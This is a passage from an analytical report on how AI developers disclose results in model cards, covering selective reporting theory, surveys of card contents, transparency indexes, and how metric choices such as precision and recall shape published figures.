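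Jung and Kwon also considered what happens when investors learn bad news from another source. A manager may then release information showing that matters are less bad than investors feared, which reveals that he had been withholding it. The inference is weaker for AI models, because a developer that publishes a better score after an outsider reports a poor one may have run the test in response rather than had the result all along.

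### Publishing the best of many results

A developer can also mislead readers with several true results if it chooses them from a larger set. A second version of Milgrom's model covers this case. The buyer can take in only a limited number of observations, and the salesman shows the most favorable ones. The buyer knows how many there are in total and concludes that each of the others is no better than the worst one shown. Readers of a launch page with room for three benchmark scores are in much the same position, except that they may not know how many scores the developer had to choose from.

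Suppose a developer runs ten equally good tests of the same ability, and each score equals the model's true level plus an independent, normally distributed error. On average, the best of the ten scores will be 1.54 standard deviations above the true level, the second best 1.00 and the third best 0.66. If the developer publishes only these three, their average overstates the true level by about 1.07 standard deviations. If the true level is 70% and the standard deviation is two percentage points, the published scores would average 72.1%.

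Confidence intervals do not solve this problem. A reader who treated the three scores as an ordinary sample would calculate a standard error of about 1.2 points for their average, but the overstatement is nearly twice that. The interval reflects chance variation within the tests and does not account for the developer's choice of which tests to report.

If a developer reports only its best three results, the overstatement is zero if it ran three tests, 0.55 standard deviations if it ran five, and 1.47 if it ran twenty. A reader who knows that there were ten tests can subtract 1.07 standard deviations and be right on average, but a reader who sees only the three scores cannot tell a lucky selection from a better model. The correction would be rougher for real benchmarks, which measure different skills and have partly shared errors, but the number of tests would still give some idea of how much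 to discount the results.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes hidden selection on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks AI models by which answers users prefer. An undisclosed policy let a few favored companies test many variants of a model in private and release only the best performer. Some of the winner's lead would reflect real differences in quality, and some would be luck. Outsiders could not separate the two without knowing how many variants had competed.

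There is also evidence that selection has not distorted benchmark scores much across the industry. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) divided benchmarks into those on which a leading developer had published a score for its own model at least once and those on which none had. It then estimated models' general ability from each group. The gap between the two sets of estimates did not differ significantly from the gaps between randomly chosen groups. But because a single published score was enough to put a benchmark in the first group, the method could easily miss a developer that left out one model's bad result.

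### How well the premises fit model cards

The first premise, that readers can check the statements, holds for some numbers in a card. Anyone with access to a model can run a public benchmark on it if the card gives enough of the settings. Outsiders normally cannot repeat tests on a version without safeguards or check counts of incidents among the company's staff. For these, readers have to trust the developer or rely on an evaluator with inside access.

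How much an evaluator helps depends on who controls publication. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) models a seller who hires a trusted certifier but can stop the certifier from reporting. The seller can prove good news and, when the news is bad, claim to have learned nothing. The certifier removes this problem only by confirming that the seller has withheld nothing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) compares several disclosure arrangements for developer-hosted reviews. In one, the company announces only that a review took place, not what it found. In a stronger one, the developer has limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions, while the evaluators keep editorial control. METR's sign-off on its summary in Anthropic's card guards against distortion but does not by itself show that an unfavorable summary would have been published.

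Knowledge of which results exist varies more. Readers expect scores on standard benchmarks, on tests in the previous card and on tests that the safety framework calls for, so p is close to 1 for these. They have little idea which internal experiments a company has run. The company itself may not know that an incident has happened. A commentary in Fortune (2026) notes that two incidents disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic had gone undetected when they happened, and that nothing guarantees the next one will be disclosed. A developer can also lower p by not running a test whose result it might not like.

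The literature review in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) credits Henry (2009) with showing that someone who does research in private may do more of it than they would in public, to offset the audience's belief that the published results are selective. System cards may have grown partly for a similar reason. If so, a long card shows that the developer did a lot of testing, but not that it published all the results.

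The premise that everyone agrees on what counts as good news is doubtful for dangerous-capability evaluations. A customer buying a security tool wants a model that finds software flaws well, while a regulator may welcome a low score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) warns that a developer might deliberately understate a model's capability to avoid regulation. The developer would not have to lie, because a test run with little effort can produce a low score that it then reports accurately. For readers of these chapters, weak tests are therefore at least as concerning as missing ones.

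Disclosure can also be costly. Smith presents a model, from Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983), in which readers know that a result exists but publishing it costs the developer c. If scores are again spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the developer withholds those below a cut-off T, readers who see nothing assume a score of T/2. The developer therefore publishes only if the score exceeds T/2 + c, which makes the cut-off 2c. If the cost is equivalent to 0.1 on the score scale, the developer withholds all scores below 0.2, and if it is 0.5 or more, the developer publishes nothing.

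For model cards, such costs come from at least three sources:

- **Trade secrets.** Smith distinguishes news that discourages competitors from news that helps them. A high benchmark score may do the first, while a description of the training method behind it does the second. This fits the usual contents of a card, with pages of scores and a paragraph on training data.
- **Legal exposure.** A written admission of a risk could help someone suing the company. But Smith notes that managers may also fear lawsuits for failing to disclose bad news in time, so the law can push in either direction.
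- **Hazardous detail.** *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) explains that publishing exact prompts can make misuse cheaper. It can also spoil the test, because it becomes harder to show that later models have not trained on the prompts. The benchmark's developers recommend public totals, with controlled access to the details for affected organizations and authorized reviewers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) suggests that similar security concerns may discourage developers from giving examples.

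These are better reasons to leave out prompts and methods than to leave out a score. A developer can usually report that a model answered 60% of a set of biology questions without revealing the questions. But a score near a danger threshold might itself attract people who want to misuse the model.

### Evidence from restaurants and laboratories

Restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, provide an unusually close test of the theory. From October 2011, county inspectors asked the manager before each routine inspection whether to post a letter grade online. Restaurants that declined appeared as "not participating". The county published the detailed violations and the grading rules either way, so a determined customer could work out the missing grade. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) analyzed about 65,000 of these inspections up to March 2013.

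Unraveling would have led almost every restaurant to post a grade, but managers agreed to post one in only 58% of inspections. Restaurants with better results disclosed more often, at rates of 66% for an A, 49% for a B and 30% for a C or D. Those that declined therefore had worse results on average. But 49% of them would have received an A, so a customer who assumed the worst about them all would have badly misjudged about half.

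At each restaurant's latest inspection, managers of the cleaner A restaurants agreed to post their grade 60% of the time, compared with 67% for the weaker A restaurants. Bederson and colleagues attribute this partly to countersignaling, in which the highest-quality sellers stay silent because they expect other evidence, such as customer reviews, to show how good they are. The weaker A restaurants need the grade to distinguish themselves from B restaurants. Unlike in the theory, managers had to decide before they knew the result, but they could often predict it, since 73% of restaurants with an A got another at the next inspection.

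Food labels show a similar pattern. Bederson and colleagues cite research on salad dressings sold before the US made nutrition labels compulsory. Many low-fat dressings had a label and most fattier ones did not, but fat content varied widely among the unlabelled products. Buyers could therefore infer that an unlabelled dressing was probably fatty, but they could not tell how fatty it was.

Evidence that compulsory disclosure improves quality is weaker than it once looked. Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that this result did not hold up with better data and methods. In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but acknowledged that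 the decline was insignificant when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. This comparison is more demanding because a regional outbreak of the kind Ho and colleagues describe would affect both areas.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment, a setting that can remove most of the practical complications. A sender had private information and could disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act on what they knew. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their decisions. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, so they had good reason to withhold unfavorable information. Readers of model cards seldom get feedback on their decisions, because they rarely find out what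 a missing result was.

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) studied a situation closer to the best-three-of-ten example, in which senders tried to influence receivers with verifiable evidence they selected from a larger pool. The results confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions, which supports applying the theory to a developer that has more test results than it publishes.

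Another experiment may help to explain why cards contain bad news. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders revealed more unfavorable information when they could disclose two attributes than when they could disclose only one, because they expected receivers to be suspicious if they disclosed just one of the two. The receivers did not become more skeptical. A developer with dozens of results may similarly publish some bad ones because it expects readers to notice gaps, even if most readers would not.

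### What the theory predicts for cards

Disclosure theory predicts that developers will report most completely on tests that readers expect to see and can repeat. Most missing results should come from internal tests and tests that only the developer can run. An omission is therefore most informative when a developer leaves out, without explanation, a score that it reported in its previous card or that all its competitors publish. OpenAI did explain why it dropped two prompt injection tests from the GPT-6 Astra card, and readers can check its reason against the scores in earlier cards.

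The simplest models also predict that developers will never publish results below the cut-off, but they clearly do. Company managers often disclose bad news too, and Smith suggests that they may want a reputation for candor or fear lawsuits. Both motives apply to AI developers, which publish cards repeatedly and face the same readers each time. Publishing bad news is some evidence of candor, but it does not show that the missing results are harmless, because a developer that wants to seem open has reason to disclose moderately bad results and withhold the worst.

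How much developers disclose is a poor basis for ranking their models. In Smith's version of the Dye model with normally distributed results, the chance of disclosure does not depend on the average quality that readers expect. A developer with a strong record has better results to publish, but readers also expect more of it, and the two effects cancel out. In Maricopa County, some restaurants with A grades also did not disclose them. A thin card is therefore poor evidence that a model is bad, although it gives readers less reason to conclude that the model is good.

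The easiest improvement would be for developers to publish a complete list of the tests they ran, including those whose scores they withhold. This would bring p close to 1 for every test on the list, and readers would know how many results the published ones came from. It would reveal few trade secrets and no dangerous prompts. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* goes further and recommends that developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial increase in risk. That would partly answer Mowshowitz's complaint about how Anthropic judged the Mythos 5.2 trial. An outside evaluator would still have to confirm that the list was complete, because a developer could omit a test from the list as easily as a score from the card.

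## What surveys of published cards find reported and missing

Several research teams have reviewed many published cards and recorded which topics each one covers. Their counts show what kinds of information developers tend to leave out. They rarely show whether a developer has withheld a bad result, because a card seldom mentions a test without giving its score. The counts also depend heavily on which cards the researchers chose and how much information they required to count a topic as covered.

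### Ordinary cards on Hugging Face

The largest count comes from *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), which studied Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share AI models, as it stood on October 1, 2022. That was two months before ChatGPT came out, so the count is now mostly of historical interest. Of the 74,970 models on the site, 32,111 had a card. This is 42.8%, although the paper's text gives the share as 44.2%. Models with a card accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so those without one were mostly models that few people used.

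| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers explained how they had trained a model, but few explained how well it worked or where it failed. The most popular models had longer cards, averaging 521 words compared with 191 for all cards, but more than half of those cards had no evaluation section. In 2022, the share of cards with a training section was rising, while the shares with evaluation and limitations sections were falling.

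Many of the sections that did exist contained little information. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in them by topic and found test results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. The results were usually a single figure for a whole test set rather than the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues had asked for. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was not intended for production use. Only about half described a specific weakness of the model or its training data, which users need to know about to avoid the model's mistakes.

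These figures are approximate because Liang and colleagues used software that searched for keywords, such as "CO2" to identify environmental sections. The software could miss a topic discussed in unusual words or count one mentioned only in passing. Of the 639 environmental sections it found, 542 consisted of standard text that a model-building tool had inserted automatically. That text may still be useful, since the tools track emissions, but it does not show that the developer considered the subject.

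Later work suggests that inconsistent wording is a serious problem for this kind of count. The *AI Transparency Atlas*, from December 2025, found 947 different section names in the cards it examined. Usage information appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52 and the licence under eight. The Atlas also graded 100 Hugging Face cards on eleven topics, marking each topic as detailed, only mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its computing requirements and the metrics used to evaluate it. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, often superficially. More than 80% had nothing on interpretability, meaning how far people can explain a model's outputs.

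The figures for coverage of evaluation, 15% and then over 90% three years later, are not directly comparable. Liang and colleagues counted every card on the site, including hobbyists' cards, while the Atlas used a small sample chosen to span different types and sizes of model. The Atlas also gave credit for mentioning metrics, which is easier than writing an evaluation section. Both surveys found that developers write more about how they built a model than about its weaknesses.

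### Shared benchmarks at the leading companies

Cards from the leading companies are far longer, and almost all of them report test results. Two tables in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, help show whether readers can compare those results. Both tables cover the same seven models, all from 2025. One lists nine well-known capability benchmarks, such as GPQA (science questions) and SWE-bench Verified (software repairs). The other lists nine safety and responsible AI benchmarks, including BBQ (social bias), SimpleQA (factual accuracy) and StrongREJECT (security). A tick means that the developer reported a score.

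Each table covers seven models and nine benchmarks, for 63 possible results. The capability table shows 36 reported results, and the responsible-AI table shows five. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each have results for eight of the nine capability benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 has results for three responsible-AI benchmarks, GPT-5.2 and Mistral 3 Large have results for one each, and the other four models have none.

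The second table does not measure how much safety testing the companies did. Stanford HAI points out that they run internal evaluations, alignment tests and red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave), but rarely report results on a common set of benchmarks. The dozens of pages on alignment in an Anthropic or OpenAI system card would get no ticks if the company had designed every test itself. xAI's Grok 4.1 has no ticks in the responsible-AI table, yet the Atlas describes its card as concentrating on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses.

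The choice of benchmarks also affects the count. BBQ dates from 2021, and at least six of the other responsible-AI benchmarks date from 2024. Some developers may have dropped the older ones as too easy, as OpenAI later did with two of its prompt injection tests. Nine different benchmarks might have produced more ticks, though probably not enough to close a gap of 36 to five.

Stanford HAI attributes the gap partly to the difficulty of designing general measures for some qualities. A measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool may not suit a medical one. This explanation works less well for jailbreaks and refusals, which developers also report inconsistently even though they are similar across products. Disclosure theory suggests another reason: few readers expect a BBQ score, so a developer loses little by leaving it out.

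### Social impact in 186 release reports

A fairer way to look for safety information is to accept any test of a topic, including one the developer invented. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) did this for seven kinds of social impact in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* Between July and October 2025, they collected 186 reports developers had published with new models, including model cards, technical reports and blog posts. They also collected 248 sources published after the models' release, 211 of them entirely by outsiders.

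Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each topic. A report scored 0 if it contained nothing on the topic, 1 for a vague statement such as "We check for X", and 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method. It scored 3 if it described the test well enough for a reader to understand the result in context. For costs and emissions, a report could also score 1 for technical details that might let someone estimate them, such as the type of chip.

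| Topic | Release reports with nothing on it | Outside evaluations found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 164 |
| Environmental cost and emissions | 59% | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 162 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 92% | 0 |

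The last column counts each model separately, so one study of ten models adds ten. Across all seven topics, 67% of the possible entries for release reports were blank. The remaining entries often gave little detail. Their mean score, estimated from the study's quarterly averages, was about 1.7, which falls between a vague mention and a result without a method. Two-thirds of the reports had nothing on bias, the subject that prompted the first model cards.

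Reuel and colleagues give an average score of 0.77 for developers' reports and 2.64 for outside evaluations. This comparison is harsh on developers because a release report scored 0 for every topic it skipped, whereas an outside study was scored only on the topics it examined, and the researchers found most of those studies by searching for the topics. Developers' average for the topics they did cover, 1.7, is a fairer comparison, but it is still well below 2.64.

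Outside evaluations cannot fill all the gaps, however. Anyone with access to a model can test it for stereotypes, but only the developer and its contractors know how many people labelled the training data and what they were paid. The search found no outside evaluations of these working conditions for any model. Estimating emissions likewise requires knowing how much computing power the developer used and where its data centers are.

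The study's quarterly figures also make it possible to calculate averages by year.

| Year of release | Reports | All seven topics | Environmental cost | Bias | Sensitive content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 17 | 0.84 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

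Environmental reporting fell the most. Part of the decline could come from a change in who was releasing models, because academic and non-profit groups reported environmental impact in more detail than companies did. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta reported tests for bias in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release. Technical difficulty alone doesn't explain the later gaps, because developers had published this information before, and some of those interviewed for the study gave political and commercial reasons. The decline was also uneven. The average for bias reporting in the third quarter of 2025 was the highest since early 2023, though it was based on only 11 reports.

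The scoring was fairly consistent, since two people who independently scored the same 390 items agreed exactly on 85% of them. The larger limitation is that Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations with bodies such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute, because those deal with subjects like biological weapons. A company could therefore test thoroughly for dangerous capabilities and still score poorly. Anthropic averaged 0.51 and reported no environmental information, while Google had the highest average of any developer at 1.30.

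### Image generators and tests that the law forbids

Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain that US law prohibits intentionally generating child sexual abuse material, even to test whether an image or video generator can produce it. Developers generally may not possess such material or train on it either, so no standard test set exists. Some developers therefore test their models on legal substitutes, and others avoid the subject altogether.

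The Atlas found one of its largest gaps in child safety evaluations. Besides grading the 100 Hugging Face cards, its pipeline scored the public documentation of 50 models of all kinds, giving each up to four points for these evaluations. Together, the models lost 116 of a possible 200 points. Some developers could not legally have run the most direct test, so a lost point is not always a sign of neglect.

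Kale and colleagues find that developers typically disclose only high-level descriptions of their safety mechanisms, though the law does not prevent them from describing their precautions. Some secrecy is justified because offenders work together to get around safeguards. But a general statement that the developer removed illegal images from the training data does not establish whether the model can still produce them, because a model can combine things it has only seen separately. Kale and colleagues trained image generators on pictures of people with blond hair and pictures of people with glasses, none showing both, and the models could then produce blond people wearing glasses.

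The same could happen with innocent pictures of children and legal adult material. A useful card would therefore need to report whether the developer also filtered out adult material, which stand-ins it tested, and how often the model combined them. Developers can do all of this without creating illegal images.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known survey of the leading companies, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, covers more than their cards. It scores developers of large general-purpose models on what they have made public anywhere, from the sources of their training data to their policies on misuse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Stanford HAI announced the results on December 9, 2025, in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, and the project's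 website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025) lists no later edition. Developers have since replaced the models in the 2025 edition, which include Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3.

The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle group. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little incentive to earn a high one.

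The results on capability tests are the most relevant to model cards:

- Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their model's capabilities. Midjourney was the exception.
- Two companies, AI21 Labs and IBM, published the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat those evaluations.
- No company adequately disclosed train-test overlap, which is the presence of test questions or close copies in the data a model was trained on.

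The last gap, whether test questions appeared in the training data, affects the meaning of almost every benchmark score in a card. A model trained on the test questions may answer them from memory, so a high score could overstate how well it would do on new ones. Readers cannot check for this without the training data, which most companies keep secret. The developer could run the check and report, for example, that 3% of the test questions appeared in the training data and what the score was without them. That would reveal very little about the rest of the data.

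IBM has shown that much fuller disclosure is possible. It earned every point for information about data, computing power and other resources used in training, and published an estimated cost of $10 million for its Granite 3 8B model. But the model was small by the leading companies' standards, and IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may value such details. OpenAI or Google would probably give away more commercially valuable information by publishing the same facts about their best models.

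The drop of 17 points between 2024 and 2025 exaggerates the decline in openness, because the test became harder. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, added 55 new ones, and made the other 36 by changing, splitting or merging older ones. For example, in 2024 a company could earn a point for a clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

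The 2025 edition also added xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose scores average 21.5. The other nine companies average about 49, so adding these four lowered the 2025 average by roughly eight points.

Companies also cooperated less. In 2024 every company in the index submitted its own report, often including facts it had not published before. In 2025 only seven did, and the researchers compiled the reports for the other six. Cooperation raises a company's score, partly because its staff can find information that an outsider might miss. The average score rose by almost ten points after companies saw their initial scores and responded.

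But some of the decline was real. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Stanford CRFM reports that Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while some other companies' scores fell by less than ten under the same new indicators. When a company stops publishing a fact it used to disclose, that is better evidence of a trend than the change in the average score.

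### Why xAI scored both 80% and 14

The Atlas and the Transparency Index came out in the same month and appear to contradict each other about xAI. The Atlas scored 50 models and placed xAI among the best developers, with about 80%, while the index ranked it joint last. The table compares their methods.

| | Atlas: about 80% | Index: 14 out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it scored | xAI models that the Atlas does not name | xAI as a company, based on Grok 3 |
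| Evidence | Results of automated web searches | Public information found by researchers and an AI agent |
| Who judged it | Three language models, by majority vote | Two researchers, with a chance for xAI to respond |
| Weight of risks, safety tests and safeguards in the model | 49% | 10% |
| Weight of training data, computing power and other resources | 20% | 34% |
| Weight of the model's use and effects after release | 10%, for intended uses only | 36% |

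The weights explain part of the difference. Much of the index covers matters that the Atlas barely touches, such as who uses a model and how a company handles incidents. xAI earned 14 points in the index: eight for its policies on use and behaviour and its advice or tools for preventing misuse, four for information about the release such as its terms of use, one for computing power, and one for capabilities.

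But the weights cannot fully explain why xAI's results differ between the Atlas and the index. Even with full marks on every other subject, a developer needs at least 29 of the Atlas's 49 points for risks, safety tests and safeguards to reach 80%. xAI must therefore have earned more than half of those points on average, but it earned none on the corresponding parts of the index.

One possible reason is that the two projects looked at different models. The index assessed Grok 3, xAI's main model in May 2025. The Atlas discusses the card for Grok 4.1, from November. If it also scored that model, the difference may be that xAI had published more about safety by then. Consistent with this, Reuel and colleagues, whose search ended in October, gave xAI 0 on all seven topics for all three of its models in their sample. However, Free Systems' later index describes Grok 4.6 as the first Grok model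 with extensive documentation, which counts against this explanation.

The automated scores may also be too high. The Atlas's pipeline searched the web for each topic, and three language models then graded what it found. Processing 50 models cost less than $3 in total, but the Atlas reports no check of the grades against human judgment. It is also unclear which subsections the pipeline scored, because the text refers to 23 and the list of weights contains 36.

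Wan and colleagues tested a similar approach on six companies, including xAI. Their AI agent often returned material that looked relevant but did not answer the question, and it took an expert to tell the difference. If the Atlas's pipeline made the same mistake, it would have credited developers with information they had not provided. For the average company, the agent also found information that the researchers had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators. Some of the gaps in purely manual surveys may therefore be facts that a developer published somewhere the researchers did not look.

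The index is the better guide to Grok 3 because its researchers named the model, applied published criteria and gave xAI a chance to offer corrections. The Atlas's 80% is weak evidence about any particular xAI model. It would be more useful if readers could see which models it covers and how many points came from topics that a document only mentioned. The Atlas gives fewer points for a mention than for a detailed account, but does not specify how many.

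A developer can fill in a field without telling the reader much. Suppose three cards each have a section on bias. The first states that the developer checked the model for bias. The second reports that the model scored 92% on a named benchmark. The third adds which groups the test covered, how the developer ran it, where the model did worst and what the test could not detect. A survey that checks only for headings would count all three as complete, while Reuel and colleagues would score them 1, 2 and 3. Only the third would help someone decide whether to use the model for a task such as sorting job applications.

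Reuel and colleagues judged how fully developers reported their tests, not whether the methods were sound. A developer could therefore earn a 3, the top score, with a thorough account of a test that was too easy to reveal any bias.

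## How the choice of metric and test settings changes the picture

Even a developer that describes its tests fully has to choose which metric to calculate and which settings to run the model with. Either choice can change a score by more than the gap between two competing models, even if all the results are reported accurately.

### Three calculations

Suppose a model answers correctly 95% of the time for nine-tenths of its users and 60% of the time for the rest, who perhaps write in a less common language. Its average accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. A second model that was right 91% of the time for everyone would rank below it, although it would serve the smaller group far better. In every 1,000 answers, the first model makes about 45 errors with the larger group and 40 with the smaller one, so a tenth of the users get 47% of the errors. Its developer could accurately report 91.5%,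 the worst group's 60%, or the simple mean of the two groups, 77.5%.

The second example is repeated attacks, which also mattered for GPT-6 Astra's prompt injection score. If an attack works 1% of the time and each try is independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The calculation assumes, however, that attempts succeed or fail independently of each other. If one attacker in 100 has a method that always works and the other 99 have methods that never do, the average success rate is still 1%, but a randomly chosen attacker's chance of success remains 1% even after 100 tries. The success rate for single attempts is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart the developer has to test repeated attempts directly, as OpenAI did in its conversational jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra.

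The third example is a detector that finds 99% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. The share of its alarms that are correct depends on how common true cases are. The table shows this for a million images.

| | Half the images are true cases | One image in 10,000 is a true case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True cases | 500,000 | 100 |
| True cases found | 495,000 | 99 |
| False alarms | 5,000 | 9,999 |
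| Share of alarms that are right | 99% | 1% |

Both columns describe the same detector. For half its alarms to be correct in the second setting, its false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. Developers often test detectors on sets with many true cases, because a realistic set would need an enormous number of images to include enough of them. A reader who applies the share of correct alarms from such a test to a real platform can be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

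### A card for a child-safety classifier

The third calculation applies directly to a model card that OpenAI (2026) published on November 16, 2026, for a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. Online platforms already use hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images and therefore cannot recognize new ones. A classifier can recognize new images, but it makes mistakes. OpenAI offers its classifier free to organizations it has vetted. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes the document as the first model card for a classifier of this kind.

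The two main metrics are precision, the share of flagged images that really show abuse, and recall, the share of abuse images that the classifier flags. Precision is one minus the false discovery rate, and recall is one minus the false negative rate, both of which appear in the smile detector's card. Moving the threshold above which a person reviews an image usually raises one metric and lowers the other.

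Here is an invented example of the choice for a platform that receives a million images a day, 100 of them abusive.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abuse images found (recall) | 95 (95%) | 80 (80%) |
| Abuse images missed | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 100 |
| Precision | 9% | 44% |

The lower threshold finds 15 more abuse images and requires 915 more reviews. A large company may readily accept the extra work, while a small one with two reviewers may fall behind and reach the worst cases late. Neither can choose a threshold sensibly from a single accuracy figure, because a classifier that never flagged anything on this platform would be 99.99% accurate.

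Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the card gives substantial detail on the trade-off between precision and recall. It also explains why precision on a held-out test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic, which ROOST considers essential for organizations planning how many reviewers they need.

The launch announcement used simpler figures. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated from user-uploaded images that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. OpenAI also said that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. The second figure follows from the first, because finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flags multiplies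 precision by about 1.9. Neither figure gives the precision itself, which could have risen from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 77%, and these increases would mean very different things to a review team.

Three early partners also reported results, each with a different metric:

- At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images. This is precision at a high threshold, and it gives no indication of how many images the classifier missed.
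- At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This depends on the company's rules for banning people as well as on the classifier.
- SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children. This is recall for one type of image, and it gives no indication of the number of false alarms.

The classifier could have performed equally well for all three companies and still produced 72%, 25% and 90%.

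### What the reviewers praised and what they still wanted

The card's most important finding comes from results broken down by race. The main detection signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. The classifier therefore missed 38.7% of Black-tagged images and 9.7% to 15.5% of the others, making it about two and a half to four times as likely to miss a Black-tagged image. As in the first calculation, an average could easily have hidden this gap. If Black-tagged images made up a tenth of the test set and recall for the rest was 88%, overall recall would be about 85%.

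Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI with making the disparity visible, and expect it to investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement. They also point out limits to what can be concluded from the card. The disparity matters most if the test set resembles real cases, which is uncertain. US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, so they are a crude way to find out which images the classifier handles badly. Other developers of these classifiers do not publish cards, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI's classifier is better or worse than theirs. Classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's database of abuse images, may well perform differently.

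ROOST adds that the card reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children and acknowledges that OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video. The card calls for shared, independent benchmarks, which would answer the main question for an organization choosing between tools. No developer can produce these benchmarks alone, because outsiders cannot legally assemble their own test images.

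The reviewers are well qualified but not detached. Margaret Mitchell, one of the five, was the first author of the original model card proposal. Camille François works at ROOST, whose free review software connected to the classifier at launch. Earlier in the year, the two of them and J. Nathan Matias had called for cards of this kind in a Tech Policy Press article, which attributes the lack of them to a highly concentrated market. Developers of general-purpose models gain users by documenting their products because hundreds of models compete, but makers of child-safety tools felt no such pressure. Publishing first is also risky, because everyone can now quote OpenAI's 61.3% while its competitors' figures remain unknown. That is a good reason not to treat the published disparity as a weakness of this classifier in particular.

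### When one number stays still and the others move

The safety tables in OpenAI's 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, an image generator, report three outcomes for each policy area, where many cards would report one. Together the outcomes cover all the test prompts, and one of them is that the user sees an unsafe image. In a mixed category that includes images of religious figures, this happened on 2.08% of prompts with the previous version and 1.53% with the new model, Flare, a difference that was not statistically significant. The other two outcomes went from 72.3% to 77.9% and from 25.6% to 20.6%, and both changes were statistically significant. If the card had reported only unsafe images, it would have shown no clear change, even though the new model behaved differently on about one prompt in 20.

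In another category, which covers violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, the new models showed unsafe images slightly more often (2.86% and 3.27%) than the old one (2.45%). These differences were not statistically significant either, so they could be due to chance, but the models may still differ in safety. With few failures, a test can miss a real increase of a third.

OpenAI also notes that it did not adjust the significance tests for the number of comparisons. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the usual 5% standard would produce at least one apparent difference 64% of the time. An isolated asterisk in a large table is therefore weak evidence. OpenAI warns that the automated labels may contain errors and that the findings apply to a fixed set of adversarial prompts, which are harder than ordinary requests.

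### Attempts, tools and computing budget

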